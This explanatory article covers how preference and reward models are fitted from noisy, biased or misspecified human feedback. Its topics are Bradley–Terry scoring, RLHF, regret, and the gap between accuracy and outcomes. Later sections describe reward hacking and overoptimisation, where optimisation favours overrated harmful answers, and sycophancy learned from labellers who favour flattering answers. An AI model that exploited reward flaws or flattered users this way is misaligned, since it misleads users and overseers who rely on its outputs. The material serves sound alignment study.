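# Safety and Robustness of Preference Models Learned from Imperfect Feedback

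## What a preference model is and how it is used

A preference model is a learned function that takes an option and returns a score, a number that estimates how much people prefer that option. The option may be a film, a flat, a route home or a paragraph of text. Nobody can observe the strength of a preference directly, so developers infer it from answers to questions, star ratings, clicks and choices between two things. Collecting this evidence is called elicitation. Software then uses the scores to choose something for a person or to train another system. Many current systems still use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, in a paper on ranking things by paired comparisons.

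A film service might choose a film for a subscriber by showing her two titles, asking which she would rather watch, and repeating this with new pairs. After a handful of answers, it recommends one film. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) deals with recommenders of this type, for catalogues of up to millions of items. The program keeps a probability distribution over possible utility functions, each of which assigns every item a number for how much she values it. It updates the distribution after each answer and recommends the item with the highest expected utility.

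Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, gather comparisons from many people and usually fit one function to all the data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes an example from PRISM, a public dataset of conversations between 21 language models and 1,500 people in 75 countries. Asked whether it knew who the South African president is, one model, Flan-T5-XXL, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change. The dataset records GPT-4's answer as the preferred one, and that judgement (the question, the winner, the loser) is one data point. The people who supply such judgements, whether paid annotators or ordinary users, are called labellers.

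A preference model is called a reward model when its scores are used to train or steer an AI system, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Typically, developers first train a language model to imitate good written answers, then fit the reward model to comparisons, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists applications beyond chatbots, including robotics, games and image generation.

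A mistake has wider effects in the chatbot than in the film service. A bad film recommendation affects one person for one evening, and that person's next answers can correct the estimate. An error in a reward model carries over into the chatbot trained with it, which will answer all its users, including people unlike any of the labellers.

### From answers to scores

Kaufmann and colleagues include rankings, numerical ratings, corrections, natural-language comments and implicit feedback among the possible kinds of evidence. Paired comparisons are the most common kind for language models, because most people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. These judgements contain noise and bias, and are occasionally dishonest.

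To turn comparisons into scores one needs an assumption about how the two are related. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of option $y$ in situation $x$; for a chatbot, $x$ is the user's prompt and $y$ a possible answer. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the chance of preferring one option to another depends only on the difference between their scores, through the logistic function $\sigma$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

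Equal scores give a probability of one half. A gap of 2.2 gives $1/(1+e^{-2.2})$, or about 0.90, so the lower-scoring option still has about a one in ten chance of winning. Doubling the gap to 4.4 brings the probability to about 0.99.

Fitting works backwards from the recorded choices. For $n$ comparisons, with $y_i^w$ the winner and $y_i^l$ the loser of the $i$-th, one looks for the function $r$ that makes the data most probable. That is the same as minimising the negative log-likelihood

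$$L(r) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^w) - r(x_i,y_i^l)\big).$$

A pair adds about 0.11 to the sum if the winner scores 2.2 more than the loser, and about 2.31 if the loser scores 2.2 more. Minimising the loss therefore gives a pair a wider score gap the more its labellers agree. If 90 labellers out of 100 choose the same answer, the loss for that pair is lowest at a gap of $\ln 9$, or about 2.2.

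In the simplest case, $r$ is a weighted sum of features, and fitting it is logistic regression on the differences between the two options' features. For a chatbot, developers commonly take a pretrained language model, replace the final layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, and train the whole model on the comparisons. When the data are perhaps twenty answers from one user, they are too few to justify relying on a single best-fitting function. *Preference Construction* (2025) instead combines the Bradley–Terry formula with Bayes' rule to maintain a probability for every candidate preference model. A contradictory answer then makes some candidates less likely without ruling them out.

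Comparisons cannot fully determine the scores. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 100 to the score of every answer to a given prompt leaves each predicted probability unchanged. A score of 7 therefore has no meaning by itself, and scores of answers to different prompts cannot be compared without a further assumption that links the two scales. The basic formula also assumes that all labellers share one set of scores, which Liu and colleagues consider one of its weaknesses.

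### From scores to choices

The most direct use of a preference model is to pick the top option. The film service can score its whole catalogue and recommend the highest-scoring title, averaging over its remaining uncertainty if it keeps a distribution. Scoring every option is impossible with text, because a prompt has far too many possible answers.

A language model that assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to each possible answer is called a policy. The reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the policy before anyone optimises it against the preference model. Best-of-N sampling draws $N$ answers from the reference policy, scores them all and returns the highest-scoring one. It needs no further training, but uses $N$ times as much computing each time it is used. With $N = 16$, the chance of drawing at least one answer from the best-scoring tenth is $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or about 81 per cent.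 A larger $N$ also raises the chance of drawing answers whose scores are high by mistake.

Training against the scores changes the policy itself. Developers want a high average score, but they do not want the policy to wander far from the behaviour it started with, where the scores are more trustworthy. They therefore subtract a penalty and maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

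averaged over prompts. The KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and is zero when nothing has moved. The penalty weight $\beta$ sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, solve this equation for $r$ and put the result into the objective. The objective becomes $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, and its maximum is at $\pi = \pi^*$. The economist Joshua Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, treats this kind of training as an exponential tilting of what the model would have produced anyway.

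The tilt is steep when $\beta$ is small. Suppose the reference policy gives answer A a probability of 10 per cent and answer B 90 per cent, and A scores 2.2 higher. With $\beta = 1$, the odds of A against B rise by a factor of $e^{2.2}$, about nine, which makes the two answers about equally likely. With $\beta = 0.5$, the factor is about 81 and A's probability rises to 90 per cent. With $\beta = 10$, it rises only to 12 per cent. The strength of the tilt at a given $\beta$ depends on the units of the score, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

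In practice nobody can compute $Z(x)$ by summing over all texts, so developers approximate the solution through repeated small updates. The best-known algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples answers, scores them and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead uses the closed form to express score differences in terms of the policy's own probabilities. Developers can then put those probabilities directly into the Bradley–Terry loss and skip the separate reward model. Liu and colleagues point out that this method still makes the same assumption about how people choose.

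Current systems seldom use a learned preference score as their only signal. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training ChatGPT on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. One update in April 2025 added another signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The relative weights of the signals shape the model's final behaviour, so choosing them means deciding whose preferences count and by how much. For mathematics and programming, developers can also use verifiable rewards, where a program checks the final answer or runs the code and returns 1 or 0. These checks are usually less noisy than human judgements, but they do not measure tone or tact.

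### Regret, and what accuracy leaves out

The natural measure of a choice is regret, the value lost by taking the chosen option instead of the best one. If the best film for tonight is worth 10 to the subscriber and the service picks one worth 7, the regret is 3. The service does not know the true values, so it has to use expected regret. *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (2020) defines the expected regret of one option against another as the utility lost by recommending the first instead of the second, averaged over all the tastes the user may still have.

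For a policy, the comparison should be with what optimisation could have reached. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, write $J(\pi)$ for the average true value of a policy's answers and define

$$\mathrm{Regret}(\pi) = \frac{\max_{\pi'} J(\pi') - J(\pi)}{\max_{\pi'} J(\pi') - \min_{\pi'} J(\pi')},$$

where $\pi'$ ranges over all policies within a fixed KL divergence of the reference policy. Zero is the best result within reach and one is the worst.

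Regret is hard to measure, so developers mostly report accuracy on held-out comparisons, which is the share of judgements kept out of the fitting in which the preferred option gets the higher score. Accuracy is little guide to the size of the gaps between scores. Halving every score changes the predicted probabilities but not the accuracy. Suppose the film service should replace the subscriber's usual choice only if she would probably welcome it, and an unwelcome replacement is nine times as bad as a missed improvement. The decision rule that Gans uses for such unequal errors sets the probability threshold at $9/(9+1) = 0.9$, which corresponds to a score gap of 2.2. Halving the scores reduces that gap to 1.1 and the probability to 0.75, which is below the threshold, so the service wrongly keeps the usual choice.

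An accurate preference model can still lead to bad decisions. Suppose a model puts the worst of 100 films first but orders the other 99 perfectly. It gets only 99 of the 4,950 possible pairs wrong, for an accuracy of 98 per cent, yet a service that recommends its top title has the largest possible regret. If a model instead puts the best film first and orders the rest at random, its accuracy is about 51 per cent, but the service has zero regret.

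Real reward models are less extreme, and their accuracy is a decent guide to how well they work in best-of-N sampling. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a test in which a reward model mostly has to find the one right answer among four. They then had 113 reward models choose among 16 candidate answers to questions in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other fields. Test scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. Wen and colleagues had earlier found a weaker relationship. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped, then treated each in turn as the true reward for evaluating the others. Accuracy predicted the quality of the result with a rank correlation of 0.75 under best-of-N and 0.61 under PPO, and models of similar accuracy could lead to quite different regret.

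Training is where the link frays. When Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models for PPO, those with middling and good scores ended up about level. Some of the top scorers often failed to improve the policy at all, because they had started from a different base model from the policy's. Good accuracy, they conclude, is a prerequisite for this use and does not suffice for it. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The correlation between accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative. (True reward here means the score from yet another reward model, as it does for Wen and colleagues, so neither experiment measures human regret.)

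Part of the explanation is that training depends on the size of the gaps between scores, which accuracy ignores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy arbitrarily slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers that the policy is likely to produce. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance of those scores, so cutting the variance a thousandfold raises the lower bound tenfold. Some ranking errors also matter less than others. Training generally draws the policy towards answers that score above its current average, so mixing up two answers far below that average does little harm. When Shang and colleagues adjusted the accuracy measure to not penalise such errors, it usually predicted the outcome of training better, though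 still not well.

There is less evidence about personal tastes, and it is less encouraging. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences. Its ranking of the models had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with their ranking under best-of-N and 0.37 with their ranking under PPO. The two older benchmarks in the comparison did worse.

Work from October 2026 gives similar evidence. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares successive versions of one reward model and finds that the most accurate version on a fixed test is not necessarily the best to train with. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), which concerns picking captions for images, retraining a reward model on verified outputs of the policy improved its picks but lowered its benchmark accuracy. The paper recommends testing a reward model on how well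 it picks the best sample from the policy it will be used with. Wen and colleagues had earlier tried a similar test with text, drawing the test answers from the model they meant to optimise, and saw no consistent benefit. The correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-N and rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO. However, they measured pairwise accuracy on those answers, not the quality of the pick.

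## How elicitation goes wrong, and which errors more data can repair

Accuracy tests treat the recorded judgements as correct. These judgements are often wrong, because four faults can make them differ from what people want.

The film service can suffer from four kinds of error. Its subscriber sometimes taps the wrong title, or her mood differs from one day to the next. This is random noise, which has no consistent direction. She may also choose documentaries over thrillers because she would like to be someone who watches documentaries. This is systematic bias, which skews her answers the same way every time. If the service only asks her about comedies, it has missing information, because her answers fit both a love and a loathing of horror films. Finally, the service may misread good answers by assuming that she picks the film she would enjoy more, when she picks the one she has not seen.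 Statisticians call this kind of wrong assumption about how people turn preferences into answers misspecification.

The faults overlap, since a bias that developers know about and build into their formula stops doing harm. Their remedies differ, however. More comparisons of the same sort average out random variation and leave the other three faults where they were. (Answers that people falsify on purpose, to steer the outcome, need defences of their own, which a later section covers.)

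### Random noise

Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B with probability 0.9, which is a score gap of 2.20 under the Bradley–Terry model, and 20 per cent of the labels then flip at random. The recorded label favours A if someone prefers A and the label doesn't flip, or if someone prefers B and it does. This happens with probability $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$, which gives a gap of only $\ln(0.74/0.26)$, or 1.05. In general, a flip rate of $\varepsilon$ changes a preference probability $p$ to $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)p$. If $\varepsilon$ is below one half, this is above one half whenever $p$ is, so A still gets the higher score. But more comparisons don't recover the original gap of 2.20, because they bring the estimate closer to 1.05.

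Larger gaps shrink proportionally more. A gap of 0.41 falls to 0.24, while a gap of 4.4 falls to 1.34. No recorded probability can exceed 0.8, so the film service, whose threshold is 0.9, would never replace the subscriber's usual choice.

The model can even get the order wrong when it ranks options that nobody compared directly. Suppose A is better than B by 4.4, C is better than D by 1.5, and D is better than B by 1.5, and labellers compare only those three pairs. If 20 per cent of the labels are flipped, the fitted gap between A and B is 1.34, and each of the other two is 0.80. The model therefore places C 1.60 above B and ranks it ahead of A, although A is really better than C by 1.4. More data would help here if they included direct comparisons of A with C.

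Developers who know the flip rate can undo its effect in the loss. Write $\ell(y)$ for the ordinary loss on the recorded label and $\ell(\bar y)$ for the loss on the opposite label. The corrected loss is

$$\tilde\ell(y) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(y) - \varepsilon\,\ell(\bar y)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

If the true label is $y$, the recorded label is $y$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and $\bar y$ with probability $\varepsilon$. Averaged over these two cases, the terms in $\ell(\bar y)$ cancel, and the coefficient of $\ell(y)$ is $[(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2]/(1-2\varepsilon) = 1$. The corrected loss therefore equals, on average, the loss on clean labels, and its minimum is again at a gap of 2.20.

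The correction makes estimates less precise. Estimating the probability of 0.9 as precisely as clean labels would allow takes about six times as many comparisons at a flip rate of 20 per cent, and nearly 70 times as many at 40 per cent. Small samples can also give impossible results. If A wins nine of ten recorded comparisons at a flip rate of 20 per cent, the corrected estimate of its true probability is $(0.9-0.2)/0.6$, or 1.17, and the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows without limit. When a large network is trained on each pair only once, this can happen on every pair, so its developers have to restrain the scores in some other way.

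Usually nobody knows the flip rate $\varepsilon$. A recorded share of 0.74 could come from a true share of 0.9 with 20 per cent flips, a true share of 0.74 with none, or a unanimous preference with 26 per cent. If the true rate is 20 per cent, the true gap is 2.20. Developers who guess 10 per cent get a gap of 1.39, and those who guess 25 per cent get 3.89, so correcting too much can be worse than correcting too little. Developers can estimate the flip rate from control questions with an agreed answer, but people probably make fewer mistakes on those than on hard questions.

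If the flip rate varies between cases, the model can't compare them accurately. If labellers flip 5 per cent of labels on everyday topics and 35 per cent on technical ones, the same true preference of 0.9 gives log-odds gaps of 1.82 and 0.49. The model then learns that people care much less about the quality of technical answers. Flips that affect one answer more than the other also bias the labels, and can reverse the order within a pair. Suppose labellers misrecord 30 per cent of the preferences for a blunt answer and 5 per cent of those for a soothing one. A true 60 per cent for the blunt answer becomes $0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.05 \times 0.4 = 0.44$, so the order reverses even though most labels are right.

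*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), an early benchmark, measured how wrong labels affect training. It trained simulated robots to walk and handle objects, using labels from simulated teachers. Each teacher knew the true reward but departed from perfect judgement in one way. One flipped 10 per cent of its labels, one chose at random with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula, and one gave too much weight to the end of each clip. Others skipped pairs of poor clips or declared ties. Two leading algorithms of the time did fairly well with correct labels, but often did poorly with the flipping teacher and the Bradley–Terry teacher. The algorithms assumed the same formula that the Bradley–Terry teacher followed, so noise in a limited number of labels was presumably enough to cause trouble even when that assumption was correct.

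On the hard task of walking on four legs, skips and ties were more useful than perfect labels that always named a winner. A tie indicates that the gap between two options is close to zero, which a forced choice cannot do. These results are now dated. Neither algorithm corrected for flipped labels, and Lee and colleagues tested one fault at a time, whereas a real person can be hasty, short-sighted and inconsistent all at once.

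### Near-certain preferences

Small errors in the labels distort the learned scores most where people nearly all agree. If a share $p$ of labels favours one response over another, the fitted gap between their scores is $\ln(p/(1-p))$. The slope of this function, $1/(p(1-p))$, rises from 4 when $p$ is 0.5 to about 1,000 when $p$ is 0.999. A rise from 50 to 51 per cent adds 0.04 to the gap, while a rise from 99 to 99.9 per cent, or nine more labels in a thousand, adds 2.3. If the labellers are unanimous, the best-fitting gap is infinite, so the gap the model learns depends on when training stops or how heavily the developers penalise large scores.

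The error also affects predictions about pairs that nobody compared. Suppose 99 per cent of people prefer A to B, and 99 per cent prefer C to B. The Bradley–Terry model then predicts an even split between A and C. If the recorded share for A over B were 99.9 per cent instead, the model would predict that 91 per cent prefer A to C. If both shares started at 60 per cent, the same 0.9-point change would move the prediction only from 50 to 51 per cent. Training a policy on these predictions passes the error on to the policy.

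Extra data helps only slowly here, because 99 and 99.9 per cent agreement differ only in the number of rare dissenting labels. Flipping 1 per cent of the labels hides most of this difference, shrinking the difference between the two reward gaps from 2.3 to 0.6.

### Systematic bias

Suppose an honest answer deserves a score 1 higher than a flattering one, but labellers unwittingly add 1.5 to the flattering answer's score because it agrees with them. The model learns a gap of $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$, and the honest answer wins 38 per cent of comparisons instead of the 73 per cent it should win.

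The honest answer has a 28 per cent chance of winning the majority by luck with five comparisons, but less than a 1 per cent chance with 101. A larger dataset therefore makes the wrong conclusion more likely, while the usual statistical measures of confidence improve.

Only the difference between two answers' scores affects a comparison, so a labeller who is equally generous to both does no harm. To correct for a bias towards agreeable answers, developers could rate every answer for agreeableness, estimate how many points it earns, and subtract them. If the data contain enough answers that are agreeable but poor, or disagreeable but good, the fit will recover the 1.5 points that agreeableness earns. But developers cannot tell from the comparisons that those points are an error, because a population that sincerely valued agreement that much would make the same choices. They need other evidence,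 such as the judgements of people with no stake in the opinion, or a later check on which answer turned out to be true.

### Missing information

Sometimes honest, accurate answers are not enough to determine what a person wants. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) separates this problem from wrong assumptions. Inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to infer what someone wants from what they do, typically finds many reward functions (rules that assign a score to each step) that explain the same behaviour equally well. People can do the same thing for different reasons, and watching them do it again does not reveal which reason is the true one.

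*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which even unlimited perfect labels are not enough to identify the best action. A safe action always brings 0, while a risky one has equal chances of winning some amount or losing 10. The risky action is the better choice if the win is 11, since it is then worth 0.5 on average, but not if the win is 9, when it is worth −0.5. Labellers who compare outcomes without error rank the win first, the safe result second and the loss last in both cases, so their labels are identical.

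A little noise would help in principle, because the share of dissenting labels shows how large a gap is. But for gaps of 9 and 11, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts only about 123 and 17 dissenting labels per million, and ordinary mistakes would far outnumber both. It is far easier to ask people instead whether they would take the gamble or the sure 0.

Another of their examples is a task that can end early, in which a traveller loses one point for every step until she reaches her goal. The best plan is the shortest route. Adding 2 to every step's score means she gains a point per step, so the best plan becomes never to arrive. If two clips are the same length, the addition raises both totals equally, so every label stays the same. Knox and colleagues found that the usual method failed catastrophically in such tasks unless they added a fix, and they suspect that this is partly why researchers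 so often make every task the same length.

### Judging the outcome or the decision

A wrong assumption can spoil good answers, as a lottery example shows. Suppose a ticket costs 2 and has a one in ten million chance of paying a million, so that buying it loses 1.90 on average. Labellers compare a clip of someone buying a ticket and winning with a clip of her walking past the kiosk. A labeller who judges by outcome prefers the first clip and one who judges the quality of the decision prefers the second, though both answer honestly and neither has made a mistake.

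Software can misinterpret the labellers' answers by applying the wrong rule to them. If it assumes that people judge decisions, it will infer from the first labeller's answer that buying lottery tickets is wise. If it assumes that people judge outcomes, it will infer from the second labeller's answer that winning a million is worse than getting nothing. Collecting more labels of either kind will reinforce the error, not correct it.

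Knox and colleagues write the two rules as formulas. The usual one, partial return, adds up the rewards $r_t$ within each clip:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{t \in A} r_t - \sum_{t \in B} r_t\Big).$$

Their alternative uses the regret of each decision in the clip:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\mathrm{Reg}(B) - \mathrm{Reg}(A)\big), \qquad \mathrm{Reg}(A) = \sum_{t \in A} \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

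Here $V^*(s_t)$ is the expected total reward from situation $s_t$ onwards if the person acts optimally, and $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the same total if the person first takes action $a_t$. Buying the ticket has a regret of 1.90 whether or not it wins. If people judge by regret, unlimited comparisons identify the best policies, and Knox and colleagues prove that this holds even when the labels contain no noise. In the gamble above, these people would prefer the risky action if a win is worth 11 and the safe action if it is worth 9.

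Knox and colleagues tested whether people judge this way by teaching volunteers a delivery game, in which a van crosses a grid of roads, and asking them to choose between pairs of short clips. After dropping participants who had not understood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average loss on held-out preferences was 0.57 for the regret rule and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for random guessing. These losses correspond to probabilities of typically 57 and 54 per cent for the choice a person actually made. Regret therefore describes the preferences better, but both rules leave most of the variation unexplained. The game involves no chance, so the experiment does not show how people judge lucky gambles.

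The choice between the regret and partial return rules mattered most when data were scarce. Both led to near-optimal driving with about 180 preferences or more, but the regret rule did so more often with fewer. The researchers collected some of the data in a second round solely to help the partial return rule, which had done worse than random driving without those data.

### How far a wrong assumption can mislead

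No formula describes exactly how people choose, so it matters whether a nearly correct one is good enough. Most of the theory on this question concerns inverse reinforcement learning. The optimality model assumes that people always take a best action. The Boltzmann model assumes that the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value, and with two options it reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

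In the worst case, a small error in the assumed model of human choice can cause a large error in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows this for any task with continuous actions, such as steering, and any set of recorded actions. The paper constructs a hypothetical person whose choice probabilities are very close to the assumed ones in every situation, as measured by KL divergence. Yet her true reward parameters are so far from the inferred ones that the squared error exceeds half of its largest possible value. This person has a spike of extra probability at exactly the recorded actions, so narrow that it hardly changes her overall behaviour. Real people are unlikely to have quirks that match a dataset so exactly.

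Hong and colleagues also prove a reassuring result for less contrived cases. With true parameters $\theta^*$ and inferred parameters $\hat\theta$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{person}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{model}})\big],$$

where both policies use the true parameters and the average on the right covers the situations $s$ that the person meets. The result requires that the data single out one reward function. It also requires that the real and assumed policies be strongly log-concave, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards in the parameters by at least $c$. Roughly, an action that has begun to lose favour as a parameter rises cannot regain it later.

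With unlimited data, the inferred parameters maximize the average log-likelihood. Because of the curvature, the average log-likelihood at a distance $d$ from this maximum is lower by at least $cd^2/2$. At the true parameters it is lower by at most the KL divergence, so the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters is at most $2/c$ times that divergence.

This version needs the curvature only in the assumed model, so it applies to the flipped labels. The KL divergence between the recorded 0.74 and the assumed 0.9 is 0.104. For gaps up to 2.2, $c$ is $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$, and the bound on the squared error is 2.3, compared with an actual squared error of $(2.20-1.05)^2 \approx 1.3$. If the model must cover preferences as strong as 99.9 per cent, $c$ falls to 0.001 and the bound becomes 90 times looser.

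Hong and colleagues tested the idea on simulated players who were short-sighted or misjudged the effects of their actions, and on ten people playing a moon-landing game. The error in the inferred reward fell as the assumed model more closely imitated the ten people's play. The test was small, since the only unknown was the landing pad's position.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which wrong assumptions are harmless when data are unlimited. The Boltzmann model still identifies the best policies if the person has some chance of taking every action and is most likely to take the best ones, even if the exact probabilities don't follow the Boltzmann formula. The optimality model tolerates no misspecification. It assumes that every action a person takes is a best one, so even a slip counts as evidence of what she wants.

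Recovering the full ranking of policies, including which of two mediocre ones is better, is harder. The Boltzmann model can then be wrong only about the temperature, which sets how random choices are overall. The full ranking matters in practice because a penalty on KL divergence usually stops training before it reaches the best policy.

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a stricter result in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They use a distance between reward functions that is 0 when the two rank all policies alike and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. If choice probabilities vary continuously with the rewards, as they do in the Boltzmann model, an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can move the inferred reward function a distance of almost 1. This can happen when options are nearly tied. If A is better than B by 0.02, people choose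 A 50.5 per cent of the time, and if A is worse by 0.02, they choose it 49.5 per cent of the time, so a change of one percentage point reverses the inferred ranking. This does not contradict the 2023 result, which holds only as long as the best action remains the most frequent.

Any error in the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step later relative to one now, can be equally damaging. If a person's discount factor is 0.98, adding 980 to the reward for one step and subtracting 1,000 from the next cancel out for her, so we cannot tell from her behaviour whether those changes are present. At a discount factor of 0.97, the same changes add a net 10, which may be enough to change the best action.

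These findings are compatible with the bound that Hong and colleagues prove, because the two teams measure error differently. In the near-tie, the two gaps differ by 0.04, so the squared error is only 0.0016, while the distance that Skalse and Abate use is 1. Skalse and Abate regard this as a defect of the squared error, since a system that optimises the inferred reward will pick the wrong option, but that option is worse by only 0.02. In the discount example, the damage depends on rewards of around a thousand that almost cancel. Hong and colleagues assume a maximum reward, and their bound for short-sighted people grows in proportion to that maximum.

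Hong and colleagues average over the data that one true reward would produce, and assume that those data identify it. Skalse and Abate object that they rarely do, and count a model as unreliable if it fails for even one possible reward, though they accept that knowing which rewards are likely could rule out many of the failures. The reassuring bound can also be too loose to guarantee anything. With five actions, rewards of at most 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, it allows a KL divergence of 500. Small errors in the assumed model may well do little harm in most tasks, as the experiments suggest, but neither theory guarantees this for a new task.

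Data on people's choices cannot always separate their preferences from the rule by which they choose. A person who always picks A may want A and choose well, or want B and choose badly, and her actions are the same in both cases. In their survey, Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a learner with a bias towards simple explanations will always face degenerate solutions of this sort. Independent knowledge of how people err is more useful. Chan, Critch and Dragan found, according to Hong and colleagues, that a learner that knows a person's type of irrationality can infer her rewards better than it could infer those of a perfectly rational person.

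## Why a mostly accurate model can still choose harmful options

A few wrong scores do little damage if nobody acts on them. They matter more when software picks the option with the highest score, because that option may be good or the model may have overrated it.

Every fitted model overrates some options and underrates others. In a model that scores films, each score is the film's true value plus an error. If the values and errors across a catalogue are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, the top-scoring film out of 100 has an average score of about 3.55, and half of that, 1.77, is error. The errors average zero over the whole catalogue, but they tend to be positive among the films that a service recommends, because it picks films with high scores and a positive error raises a film's score. Economists call this the winner's curse,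 after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

So far the chosen film is disappointing but not harmful. It is still worth 1.77 more than a random one, and the advantage grows to 2.29 with 1,000 films to choose from. Harm also requires that some of the overrated options are bad, which no theorem can establish. This may be false for a catalogue of vetted children's films, where the worst choice is a dull one. There is a reason to expect it for language models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that strong optimisation pushes a policy towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

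If a preference model overrates some harmful options, selecting more strongly for high scores can produce more harm even though nearly all the scores are right. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the reference policy's answers is harmful, and that the preference model scores it above all others but orders every other pair correctly. About 0.2 per cent of random pairs include the harmful answer, so the model's pairwise accuracy is 99.8 per cent. Best-of-N returns the harmful answer whenever it is among the $N$ draws, which happens with probability $1 - 0.999^N$. This probability is 0.1 per cent for a single draw, 9.5 per cent for 100 draws and 63 per cent for 1,000.

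Whether this is a good bargain depends on how bad the harmful answer is. Let the harmless answers have true values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let the harmful one be worth −10. The best of $N$ harmless answers is worth $N/(N+1)$ on average, so the expected value of the answer returned is

$$0.999^N \cdot \frac{N}{N+1} - 10\,\big(1 - 0.999^N\big).$$

| Answers drawn | Chance of returning the harmful answer | Average true value |
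|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.49 |
| 9 | 0.9% | 0.80 |
| 100 | 9.5% | −0.06 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −5.96 |

Nine draws is the best number. Beyond that, each extra draw adds less to the quality of the harmless answers than it costs in harm. The average score goes on rising throughout, so developers who watched only the score would see steady improvement. (Researchers have measured curves of this shape, known as overoptimisation, in real reward models; a later section covers them.)

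Training a policy against the scores has the same effect as drawing more answers. Suppose the harmful answer scores 2 higher than all the others, which have equal scores. The tilted policy then gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.7 per cent at $\beta = 1$, 5 per cent at $\beta = 0.5$ and 75 per cent at $\beta = 0.25$.

### What the objective leaves out

The example above assumed that one answer was overrated. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows how overrated options arise without any noise, when a system correctly scores everything it measures but ignores something else people care about.

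They describe the state of the world by $L$ attributes, $s_1$ to $s_L$, and assume that people want more of each, so true utility $U(s)$ rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are possible, where $C$ also rises with every attribute. At this limit, increasing one attribute requires decreasing at least one other. A machine receives an objective that depends on only $J < L$ of the attributes and maximizes it within the limit.

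Their example is a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and screen space. The designers include only revenue and quality in the objective because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure.

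Suppose the feed starts with revenue and quality at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a true utility of 16. Optimisation shifts resources towards revenue and quality. Utility peaks at 20 when all four attributes reach 5, but the shift continues because the partial objective can still rise. When revenue and quality reach 7 and the other two fall to 1, utility is back to 16. The process ends with revenue and quality at 7.07 and diversity and well-being at 0, for a utility of 14.1. The last 1 per cent of improvement in the objective, from 14 to 14.14, lowers true utility by almost 2 points.

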